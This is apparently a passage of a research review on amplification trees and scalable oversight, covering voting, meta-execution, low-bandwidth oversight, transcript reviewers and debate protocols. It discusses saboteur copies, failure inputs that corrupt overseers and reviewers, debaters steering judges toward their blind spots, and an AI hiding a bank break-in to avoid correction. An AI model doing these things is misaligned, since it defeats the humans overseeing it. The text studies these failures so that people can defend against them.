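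A careful overseer's error rate would be far below all these limits, so random noise alone is no reason to think that a very large tree must fail. But the comparison with gates is imperfect. A gate has one right output, whereas many questions have several good answers, and a faulty gate can't read the other gates' outputs and work out how to mislead them.

### How many copies a larger tree needs

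The number of copies needed for voting grows much more slowly than the tree. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied decision trees, which are plans for asking a series of questions where each question may depend on earlier answers. Every answer has a fixed chance of being wrong, independently of the others. To keep the chance of a wrong final result to at most Q in a plan with d steps, it is enough to ask each question a number of times proportional to log(d/Q) and take the majority answer. Each step is then wrong with probability at most Q/d, so the chance that any of the d steps is wrong is at most Q.

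A run through a decision tree follows a single path, while an amplification tree uses all its branches, so the total number of questions N takes the place of d. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, a high error rate for an overseer. Each question then needs 45 copies for a less than 1 percent chance that any group in the standard tree fails. A tree a thousand times as large needs 57 copies per question.

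Some tasks need even less redundancy. Feige and colleagues compared two questions about a list of zeros and ones: whether the number of ones is odd, and whether there are any ones. A single wrong reading reverses the answer to the first question, and they proved that the number of readings per item must grow with the logarithm of the list's length. Evans and Pippenger (1996) showed in *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* that this holds for the average list as well as the worst one. For the second question, a fixed number of readings per item is enough on average, however long the list is.

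A tree's position between these two cases depends on how its nodes use the answers they receive. There is no general theory of this. *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) notes that most research has focused on particular functions, often those Feige and colleagues had already studied.

One of their methods suggests where to put extra copies. To find the best of many teams when the better team doesn't always win, they have each pair of teams play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The later rounds have few pairs, so the extra games add little to the total, and a mistake in those rounds would eliminate a team that had already beaten many others. Similarly, an amplification tree has few questions near its root, and a mistake there can undo a lot of correct work below. The top five levels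 of the standard tree contain only 11,111 of its 1.1 billion questions, so giving each of these a hundred extra copies would add about 0.1 percent to the number of calls. This would protect the root's own judgment very well, though it wouldn't correct bad information from below.

The best practical demonstration so far is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At each step, the system made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, giving it the current position and the previous move and asking for the next move and the resulting position. It sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every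 other. The system completed the solution without a mistake.

If a call errs with probability e and all errors agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes goes to the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ).

Most calls in the experiment had an error rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a lead of two votes would leave about one expected mistake in the whole solution, and a lead of three would leave about 0.001. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as in the result of Feige and colleagues. By the same formula, a lead of four would be enough for the standard tree's 1.1 billion questions.

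This is evidence that voting at every step can work over a million dependent steps, but the conditions were very favourable. The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step had one right answer, and the program could count votes by checking whether two answers were identical.

Mistakes were not spread evenly over the steps. In a trial on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model had become confused.

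### Unequal copies and less time to think

Copies in Christiano's scheme talk before they vote, so a saboteur can try to persuade the others, which a faulty Towers of Hanoi agent doesn't do. The scheme works only if the copies are about equally able. Christiano gave the extreme case of two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence, which would probably get its way despite having only one vote in three.

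A less extreme imbalance can also make voting harmful. The chance that a group of three contains at least one saboteur is about 3e. Even if the two sound copies never accept a terrible proposal, the saboteur can cast the deciding vote for whichever of their own proposals is more likely to go wrong. Sound copies as capable as the saboteur can compensate by looking for the better proposal themselves, but a much cleverer saboteur can exploit flaws that they cannot see. In the worst case, every group with a saboteur fails, and the failure rate is about three times that of a copy working alone.

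Copies of one person would normally be about equally able, so a copy that fails by chance has no special advantage. Equal ability is a less safe assumption for trained models, since a version that has learned to deceive might also be better at arguing than its opponents.

Unequal reliability among agents can also do damage without malice. In one set of tests in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, the strongest of three agents rarely failed. In the model used for the analysis, most of the trio's failures came from the two weaker agents failing on the same task, which was conservatively counted as outvoting the strongest.

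Christiano was also concerned about time. Redundancy in a computer requires extra hardware, but each part does the same work as before. A copy of the overseer with one day per question has to spend some of that day proposing, criticizing and voting. If this takes half the day, three copies can do only as much thinking as three people with half a day each, and they may not be able to answer a question that needs a full day. They could split the question further, but this adds nodes, and each new node adds more votes. Christiano said it wasn't clear whether the lost time could be made up.

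## The case that splitting questions keeps them harmless

Voting doesn't help when every copy of the overseer fails on a question, because every vote then comes from a copy that has failed. When most but not all copies fail, voting makes failure slightly more likely. If 60 percent of copies fail on a question, for example, a majority vote of three fails 65 percent of the time and a majority vote of five fails 68 percent of the time. Security amplification instead aims to prevent any copy from reading such a question.

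### Making attacks harder to find

Each round of security amplification should multiply the work needed to find a failure input. Suppose finding a message that corrupts a lone overseer takes 10⁸ attempts. If every round makes the search ten times as long, twelve rounds raise it to 10²⁰ attempts. Adding 10⁸ attempts per round instead would bring the total to only 1.3 × 10⁹, which a determined attacker could still manage.

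The group only has to be harder to attack than its members, not cleverer. A model trained on the group's answers should inherit its resistance and can become the building block for the next group. The procedure has to work without anyone knowing which inputs cause failures, since the attacker may be smarter than the overseer. It can't remove weaknesses that the training process introduces, and it probably can't help an overseer who already fails on a sizeable share of random questions.

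Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest message that corrupts one copy, and let k⁰ be the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, a group of copies could take a message more complex than kᴬ, break it into pieces simpler than kᴬ, and answer it without any copy reading a piece complex enough to corrupt it. Corrupting the group would then take a more complex message than corrupting a single copy. Building groups out of groups would raise the required complexity again, until nobody could construct an attack in practice.

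Christiano listed five things that this plan needs:

1. a procedure for breaking questions down;
2. a suitable definition of complexity;
3. an argument that every question more complex than k⁰ breaks into strictly simpler pieces;
4. an argument that every question simpler than k⁰ is safe;
5. an argument that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

He had a working program for the procedure and a rough sketch of the definition. He called the behaviour of the group an important open problem.

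### Reading a message without seeing it

Ordinary splitting isn't enough, because a node has to read a question before dividing it, and a failure input in the question makes the node fail first. In Christiano's procedure, *meta-execution*, nodes handle messages through pointers, which are labels that let a node pass on content without looking at it.

Pointers are useful for ordinary work too. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, an organization that studied how to split up reasoning, gives the example of sorting a list with a million elements. The list is too long to give to the first node directly, but a node can write "sort the list [purple]", where [purple] is a pointer to the list, and get back a pointer to the sorted list.

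A node can do four things: look at what is behind a pointer, create a fresh copy of the overseer, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by giving an answer. Each action uses part of a limited budget. When a copy reads a message, the system also keeps the earlier version of that copy, which has no memory of the message.

Christiano's test case is an overseer who fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose the tree receives the message "Hugh is not playing solitaire". Meta-execution would handle it roughly like this:

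1. The top node sees only "the string with list of characters [x]" and asks other copies to divide the string into words.
2. One copy looks at each word. The top node now has "the sentence with list of words [x]", where every word is represented by a copy who has read it and can answer questions about it.
3. Further copies ask about these words and build up a description of the meaning, such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Behind [y] is "does not satisfy the property [z]", and behind [z] is "is currently performing action [w]".
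4. Any node that has to act on the message works with these descriptions and opens only the pointers it needs.

One copy has read "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire", but none has read the phrase.

Christiano also considered an overseer who fails just from thinking of the phrase. A copy that has seen "not playing so" might guess the rest, and nodes write many sentences of their own, any of which could contain it. He suggested that nodes treat the input with suspicion and vary their behaviour at random, so that an attacker can't dictate what they write. The attacker would then have to create a situation where nodes are likely to produce the phrase despite these precautions, which is probably much harder than typing it into a message.

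The phrase might still turn up by accident in a long computation. But if nodes choose their words at random, another copy doing the same job would probably not produce it, so voting could correct the error. Security amplification would then have turned an input-driven failure into a chance failure.

None of this helps if the dangerous phrase is common. Christiano thought that an overseer who fails on "one more" was probably beyond help. The procedure also seems to need a great deal of computation, since a thousand-word letter would require a thousand copies just to read the words. He proposed working in stages. Once a model has learned to handle sentences safely, the next round can divide the letter into sentences instead of words and let the model handle each one.

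### Measuring how simple a question is

To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking a question at random by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might write down a random string, ask about something in his own life, or divide all questions into a hierarchy and toss coins to move down it. Half of the time, he picks a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

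k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, and a 20-bit question comes up about once in a million draws. A question that is simple in this sense can still cause a failure, but testers who draw questions from µ would probably come across it, so they could find the failure before anyone relied on the tree.

If the question is drawn from a distribution η, the complexity of η is the maximum of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. Roughly, this is the logarithm of the number of draws from µ needed to get one draw from η. Christiano suggested that it might be more useful to smooth this measure by taking the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small distance ε of η.

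Because half of the draws are subquestions, a question and its parts are comparable. Suppose that Q′ could come up in answering any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each of these has N subquestions. One way to draw Q′ is to draw one of these parents and then pick Q′ from its N parts, so

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

If the actual parent Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents, the right-hand side is greater than µ(Q), so µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q) and k(Q′) is less than k(Q).

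A split makes the question simpler if someone who saw only a subquestion would have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing its parent, where N is the number of subquestions. With 16 subquestions, that chance is 1/32, or 1/2⁵, so each subquestion must discard about five bits of information about the parent. With the standard tree's ten subquestions, each must discard about 4.3 bits. "When did [a] happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu, or thousands of other things. A node that copies a suspicious paragraph into its subquestion discards almost no information about the parent.

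If the condition were barely met, questions would get simpler only very slowly. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack, felt unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰, and was unsure about the range between. These numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits. For the formula to guarantee a drop from 100 bits to 27 over the standard tree's nine levels, each subquestion would have to discard about 12.4 bits, which would require about 5,600 equally likely parents. The 12.4-bit estimate is pessimistic, because µ can also produce a simple question in other ways, but it is far above the minimum of 4.3 bits.

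Christiano wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use". He thought a better analysis would need a way of splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions. He invited others to work on the problem.

### How little a node may read

William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) showed how much this plan differs from the usual picture of a person at every node. In that picture, which Saunders calls *high-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and reads as much as time allows. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, the overseer reads only messages from a fixed, finite set and passes on everything else without reading it. This restriction applies to both the question and the replies.

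If the set of messages is small enough, people can check how the overseer responds to each one. They could even replace the overseer with a lookup table of those responses. So anyone who doubts that a huge number of lookups in such a table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

Saunders converted Christiano's two figures into approximate message lengths:

| Kind of message | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
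| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Udell, citing Saunders, reported Christiano's estimate that a message of about six common English words is safe. Whether six words are within the limit depends on which words the sender may choose. Six words of typical text are well inside it, but six arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10²⁴ messages, a range where Christiano was unsure. Udell agreed with the estimate because he found it hard to see how such a short sentence could turn a thoughtful researcher against the project. He also pointed out that short messages limit contagion, because a node that comes across a long failure input in its own work can't send all of it to its neighbours.

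The limit has to apply to everything a node reads, because a long persuasive message can arrive in short instalments, as the commenter on Udell's essay pointed out. This makes the limit much tighter. A node that reads one question and ten replies, each from a list of 10⁸, sees one of 10⁸⁸ possible combinations. To keep the number of combinations at 10⁸, each of the eleven messages could take only about five different forms, which is enough for "yes", "no" and "unclear" but too few for most conversations.

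Alternatively, a node could read one short message and then hand over to a copy that hasn't seen it, so that a long attempt at persuasion would never build up in one person's mind. But the tree would still have to keep track of the conversation somewhere, so the attempt could affect what the tree does even if it persuades nobody.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of amplification, and one commenter argued that an attacker could rebuild an attack inside meta-execution. A node can keep a row of symbols behind one pointer and the current position in that row behind another, then ask copies what to write next. Repeating this step can run any computer program, within limits on time and memory. A message might get the tree to run a hostile program this way, even though no copy reads anything worse than "replace the 0 with a 1 and move right".

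Most useful computer systems can run any program, so that ability isn't a flaw in itself. The danger is that the message might determine which program runs. A careful overseer would refuse an open request to run unknown code, but the commenter pointed out that attackers don't always need to supply code. In return-oriented programming, they take over a computer by stringing together fragments of programs already on it. An overseer's sensible habits for dealing with a letter might provide similar fragments.

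Saunders added that the small pieces could make such an attack harder to detect. A person who saw the whole message might notice that it contained a program, but copies who each see one word can't, so the tree as a whole might not be safer even though its individual nodes would be.

Christiano hoped to handle patterns that spread through a group and turn harmful by applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups as well as to individuals. He later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution "on its own can't work", although he still found the basic approach plausible. He gave no reason in the note, so it isn't clear whether the problem of harmful patterns changed his mind.

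A tree can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose a node asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions seem harmless, but the description is only approximate, and the behaviour that best fits it may include preventing the user from correcting it.

In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano recommended asking what to do given a description of the user's values that is identified as a best guess. That wording leaves room to ask the user for more information and to reject a plan that would take away their control. For the same reason, a node that asks for the fastest way to make toast should ask for that method's disadvantages at the same time.

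Wei and Saunders had both misunderstood Christiano's original example, and Wei guessed that most readers had too. The misunderstanding matters because an overseer has to recognize questions like that one before asking them. Christiano accepted that being sensible wouldn't be enough and was counting mainly on theoretical progress to show which kinds of optimization are dangerous.

### Arguments that convince at every level

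Some arguments are dangerous because of what they mean, so splitting them into words gives no protection. Christiano worried about *unreasonably compelling arguments*, which convince people without giving them good reason to change their minds. Someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound, and meta-execution helps only if that judgment can also be split into pieces.

In the abstract version, a node decides how to answer "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" without reading the argument, because the content is behind pointers. Other nodes check individual steps, and the first node reviews a record of how they reached their conclusion. Christiano counts an evaluation as mistaken if someone who fully understood how it worked wouldn't think it should have persuaded them.

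If a bad argument survives this review, either some step was wrong or the node misjudged the record. Further splitting may expose a bad step. It is less clear what to do about an argument that convinces the overseer directly, again when the overseer reviews the record, and again in every further review of that review. If such an argument exists, attacking the tree is no harder than finding it, however many rounds of review are added.

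Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of such a plainly wrong argument. He also doubted that "unreasonable" was the right word for one, since the overseer would accept it for reasons they endorse on reflection.

But a mistaken general belief might produce one. Suppose the overseer believes that bad luck evens out, and reads that the car has broken down three times since January and is therefore due for a quiet year. The conclusion follows from the belief, and a copy who reviews the reasoning approves it because they share the belief. A careful overseer wouldn't make this mistake, but could make a subtler one. Christiano's answer is reasonable if the tree only has to reproduce the overseer's considered judgment. It is less satisfactory if the tree's answer also has to be correct, as it does for someone deciding whether to repair the car.

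Splitting also stops at intuitions that nobody can break down. Christiano's example is a person who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. This example is close to the threats that worry Udell. The tree could put many variants of the question to different copies, look for reasons to distrust intuition in this case, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence instead of obeying it. If an intuition passed all these tests, Christiano again wasn't sure it should count as a vulnerability.

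### Skills that don't survive splitting

A person translating a French sentence uses knowledge that they can't fully explain and can apply only by reading the sentence. If no node is given the whole sentence, the translation will be worse. After enough rounds, the tree may be unable to translate French at all and able only to suggest that the user consult a dictionary.

Christiano was willing to accept this loss. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common questions. He cared about whether enough copies of it could still become arbitrarily capable together, partly by learning to use outside experts safely.

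Christiano was encouraged by a game about the contents of a picture, which he had played three times. One player might claim that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then back this up by claiming that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the edge of an ear. If the players still disagree when they get down to a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano thought that an honest player could win quite easily, so a tree should be able to classify the picture by following the same steps in reverse. A commenter on Saunders's post replied that this works only when people can say what distinguishes the categories. People can, for example, tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

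In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei argued that splitting would damage more than specialist skills, because understanding an ambiguous request and working out what would be helpful also depend on knowledge that people can't put into words. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally and misread them without noticing. Consulting outside people wouldn't solve this, because large questions might corrupt them and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know.

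Christiano called this "a reasonable but not decisive objection". In his terms, an AI that hacks a bank because it was told to make money, not knowing that its user would object, has made a mistake of competence. If it hides the break-in to avoid correction, it has stopped being corrigible. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that becomes more competent as the tree grows without ever turning against the user. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that it would use a core people explicitly understood, rather than a messier one learned from humans.

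Wei wondered why this would need a human, since if every step has to be explicit, the copies are "human transistors" and a programmer could write the procedure directly. Christiano answered that such a program might be exponentially slow, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete. He added that even a person restricted to small questions can express much more than handwritten rules.

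Saunders thought that an overseer who reads a lot could be competent but might turn against the user, while one who reads very little could stay well-intentioned but be incompetent. He wasn't sure that any amount of reading in between would leave the overseer both competent enough and well-intentioned enough.

There is little experimental evidence. Christiano tried meta-execution in a programming project for part of a summer and became more optimistic about the general idea, but ambivalent about its practical use. A forum question, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, reports that Ought's attempts to split up reasoning failed and made many people pessimistic. The post gives no data, so it is weak evidence. It also notes that Ought wanted subproblems that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. Low-bandwidth oversight does require tiny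 pieces, so such a failure would be stronger evidence against it than against a tree whose nodes can read long messages.

One commenter on Saunders's post proposed letting a high-bandwidth tree design the low-bandwidth overseer, since people might be able to check a design they couldn't have produced. Another objected that a failure input could corrupt the high-bandwidth tree, which might then include that input in its design and corrupt whoever checks it. The reply was that the high-bandwidth tree could be much smaller. A tree of 10²⁰ questions might be very likely to fail while one of 10¹⁵ was both safe enough and large enough to design the overseer. By the earlier formula, a failure rate that gives the smaller tree a 1 percent chance of failure would cause about a thousand failures in the larger one. Nobody knows whether 10¹⁵ questions would be enough, and the people who check the design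 would still have to read it.

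## The case that failures can be caught before they matter

A tree with 1,100 failed nodes can still give a good answer if a checker catches the failures in time. Catching failures may be easier than preventing them, because a checker doesn't have to know beforehand which questions are dangerous. But most of the proposed checkers are copies of the same overseer or rely on a human judge, so they can fail too.

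### Refusing to answer

Udell would start by giving the overseer a rulebook. It might forbid unconstrained searches and require the reply "unable to safely answer this question" to anything about politics or decision theory. Decision theory is the study of rational choice, and the credible threats he describes come from it. The overseer follows the rules while producing the training examples, and the model should learn to follow them too. One objection is that the people who write the rules would have to foresee every danger. Udell thinks they can avoid this by ruling out whole subjects, including harmless questions.

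A refusal does less damage than a lie, because the node that receives it knows something is missing and can try another route. If nodes refuse one question in a million, the standard tree contains about 1,100 refusals. If every refusal forced the node above it to refuse too, the tree would almost never answer anything, so nodes have to be good at answering without the missing piece.

The commenter who thought Udell was overselling his remedies asked whether people would then have to do without the tree's help on moral and social progress. Udell thought they would, because people reason too badly about politics, and he thought a later AI system, built with the tree's help, could take it on. He worried more about decision theory, because the tree might need it to finish the research it was built for, and he admitted that his answer here was inadequate.

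A model might also break the rules. The commenter who imagined an overseer saving the world by answering "42" pointed out that a node may someday have a stronger reason to break a rule than the overseer had during training. The training examples don't determine what a model does in that case, so some models would follow the rule and others would break it. A rule also doesn't change a node's goals, so if the rules forbade "42", that overseer would look for a permitted way to convey it.

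Refusal can also come too late, since a node may have to read a dangerous message to the end before recognizing it.

### Reading another node's transcript

Udell's other check, based on a proposal by Christiano, gives every node a reviewer, a second node that reads a record of the first node's work and looks for signs that the first node has stopped cooperating. The tree throws away the work of any node that looks suspicious. Reviewing every node roughly doubles the work needed to run the tree.

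If reviewers miss a fraction m of the failures, the expected number that get through is mpN. If the failure rate is one in a million and reviewers miss one failure in a hundred, about 11 of the standard tree's 1,100 failures get through. To bring the expected number down to 0.01, reviewers could miss only about one failure in 110,000.

Reviewers can raise many false alarms without adding much work, however. If they wrongly reject one good answer in a thousand, they will reject about 1.1 million good answers in the standard tree, a thousand for every real failure. A fresh copy can answer each of those questions again, which adds only 0.1 percent to the work. If reviewers reject the fresh copies' answers too, the question itself is probably the cause, and the tree can drop it.

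False alarms are a bigger burden when people have to look into them. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites the South Wales Police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich could imagine a careful organization coping with that many false alarms, but not a police officer in the middle of a gunfight.

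The bigger weakness is that a reviewer who reads the whole transcript also reads whatever made the first node fail. A failure input that turned the first node into a saboteur may do the same to the reviewer, who will then approve the sabotage. Reviewers are most useful against chance failures, which voting already handles well. The reviewer could instead read only the answer, or handle the transcript through pointers as in meta-execution, but either would make subtle sabotage harder to see.

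William Saunders suggested to Udell that two AI systems could argue about whether a question is too manipulative for a node to look at. A human judge would then decide without having to read the question.

### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a general method of supervision. One AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human decides which system won. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each system to expose the other's errors.

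*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. The attacker claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The attacker then claims that a software library behaves differently at one of those steps. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check a version number and doesn't need to understand the program.

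A debate like this follows a single path down the tree of possible questions. In the standard tree, the path would pass through nine levels and end at one of a billion bottom questions, and the human would judge only that one. A human who fails once in a million questions would misjudge only one debate in a million if the debaters had no influence over which question the human judged, but choosing that question is most of what debaters do.

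The commenter with the "42" example objected that a debater wins by convincing the judge "by whatever means", which is the problem that debate is supposed to solve. A debater in training is in effect searching for messages that sway a human, the kind of search that Udell's rules forbid. The defence is that the opponent is just as capable and can warn the judge, but a warning comes too late if reading the message is enough to corrupt the judge.

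Experiments show some benefit, but they don't yet test this well because the judge has usually been another language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a weaker model judged a stronger one, debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without properly doing the task). The judge scored only the final answer, so if it noticed a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to work out the right answer alone. People overseeing a much more capable system often couldn't do that. According to the paper, a judge may also find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one on questions of value or questions without a clear answer.

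### Errors that average out and errors that debaters can find

A judge's random mistakes do little harm when training uses rewards. Suppose a good plan deserves a score of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, and the judge randomly swaps the two scores 1 percent of the time. The average scores become 0.892 and 0.108, and a system that learns to maximize its average score will still choose the good plan every time. Christiano worried less about rare failures in reward-based training than in imitation because they change the average scores so little.

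Imitation gives no such protection, because a model that imitates the overseer learns to do each thing as often as the overseer does. If the overseer sabotages 1 percent of answers, a perfect imitation will too, and each round of splitting then multiplies the failures. Reward training also has a limit. Christiano noted that a system that learns imperfectly may keep some chance of making a bad decision, and amplification could make that chance too large.

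Averaging works only if the judge's failures are independent of the plan. If the harmful plan includes a message that makes the judge give it full marks, its average score is 1, and training will favour it over the good plan. A system trained to imitate the overseer would produce such a message no more often than the overseer does, whereas training on rewards would push a system towards producing one.

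Debate theory has mostly dealt with the random kind of error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. On each question z, the oracle O says "yes" with some fixed probability, to allow for human inconsistency. A procedure M consults the oracle many times and then gives its own yes-or-no answer. The main theorem requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that for any other oracle O′ and any input,

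|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × max |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|,

where the maximum is over all questions z. If nobody's probability of saying "yes" to any question changes by more than 0.001, the probability that M says "yes" changes by less than 0.001K.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater, Alice, leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. The second debater, Bob, objects. Human raters then look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

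The number of human judgments grows with K², so for a procedure with T steps the method saves effort only if K is well below √T. For 1.1 billion steps, √T is about 33,000. A tree that needs every bottom-level answer to be right far exceeds this limit, because small shifts in a billion answers add up, making K about a billion. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires putting a disputed question to the raters roughly 20 million times, though the constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary.

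The Lipschitz condition doesn't help with failure inputs. It limits the effect of a small change in the answers, but a failure input can move the overseer from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong on a single question. The largest difference is then close to 1, and for any K above 1 the formula allows M's answer to change completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left as an open problem whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong on some subset of questions.

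Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of that paper, returned to this problem in 2025 in the UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. He also lets Bob choose any set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions and overwrite the human's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

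It is hard to say what "a fraction of all questions" means, because debaters don't pick questions at random. People may be wrong on only one in a million of the questions they normally meet. But if training teaches debaters that the judge is unreliable about some obscure topic, they can steer every debate towards it, and the judge may be wrong most of the time. Developers can see which questions trained debaters end up asking, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

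A commenter raised another problem with an example about computer programs, which also applies to the car. Far fewer than one in a million of the questions people ask are about one particular car. If ε is one in a million and Bob chooses his set after hearing the question, he can overwrite every answer about this car, and Alice can't win even if she is right. Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions where nobody knows the right answer. Someone replied that expert teams with more time could check some of them. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which the replier conceded "isn't amazing".

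Bob's set is also far too large to write down. Irving proposed freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff always starts from the same frozen state, so his verdict can't depend on how the debate is going. Testing him on random questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have thought about a great many possible questions in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid this.

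Steered errors may arise outside debate too. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimization pressure on AI researchers will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. This pressure is weaker for a tree that learns by imitation, which is one advantage it has over debate.

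### Flaws too well hidden to find

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Alice divides each range he picks into ten more, and he will almost certainly end up at a true claim.

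Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up on its own in debate experiments. In a tree of the standard size with one false claim on the bottom level, an attacker who guesses at every step has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching that claim. Here both debaters know that the flaw exists and still can't find it, whereas the counting argument is about a rare failure that nobody looks for.

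Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check, which loses most of the efficiency of a recursive debate. In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the estimate was.

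If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice picks one, which is most likely true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his estimate there is off by only one point, and her reward soon becomes tiny. Hiding the flaw no longer helps Alice, because she would have to know where it is to benefit from Bob's uncertainty.

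The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- An honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that her argument uses, for nearly all questions.
- Her argument is *ρ-stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related.
- Each claim splits into only a few subclaims. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.
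- The human's judgment at the end is right.

If stability fails, Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may lose too. The protocol then rejects some true answers, which is a safer mistake than accepting false ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it uses the true answers to construct him, so in practice training would have to find him. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers, who then became co-authors, found and fixed the error.

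Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed the restriction to averages. In their protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too much on single subclaims. An example is a claim that most of 99 papers support a conclusion when Alice counts only 50 in favour, since one bad paper would overturn it. If her argument passes this test, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. With d levels, he catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For nine levels with ten subclaims each, and an Alice who says that all ten are true, this gives:

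| A claim is true if | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all ten subclaims are true | 10 | at least 1 in a billion |
| at least nine are true | 5 | at least 1 in 2 million |
| at least eight are true | 3.3 | at least 1 in 51,000 |
| at least six are true | 2 | at least 1 in 512 |

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. In the first row, finding one hidden flaw takes roughly as many judgments as there are questions at the bottom of the tree. Debate therefore can't check a tree with few human judgments if any single failure can ruin the answer. One method in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, uses no second debater but has a similar requirement. It works for computations whose result stays correct despite errors in a small fraction of the human answers.

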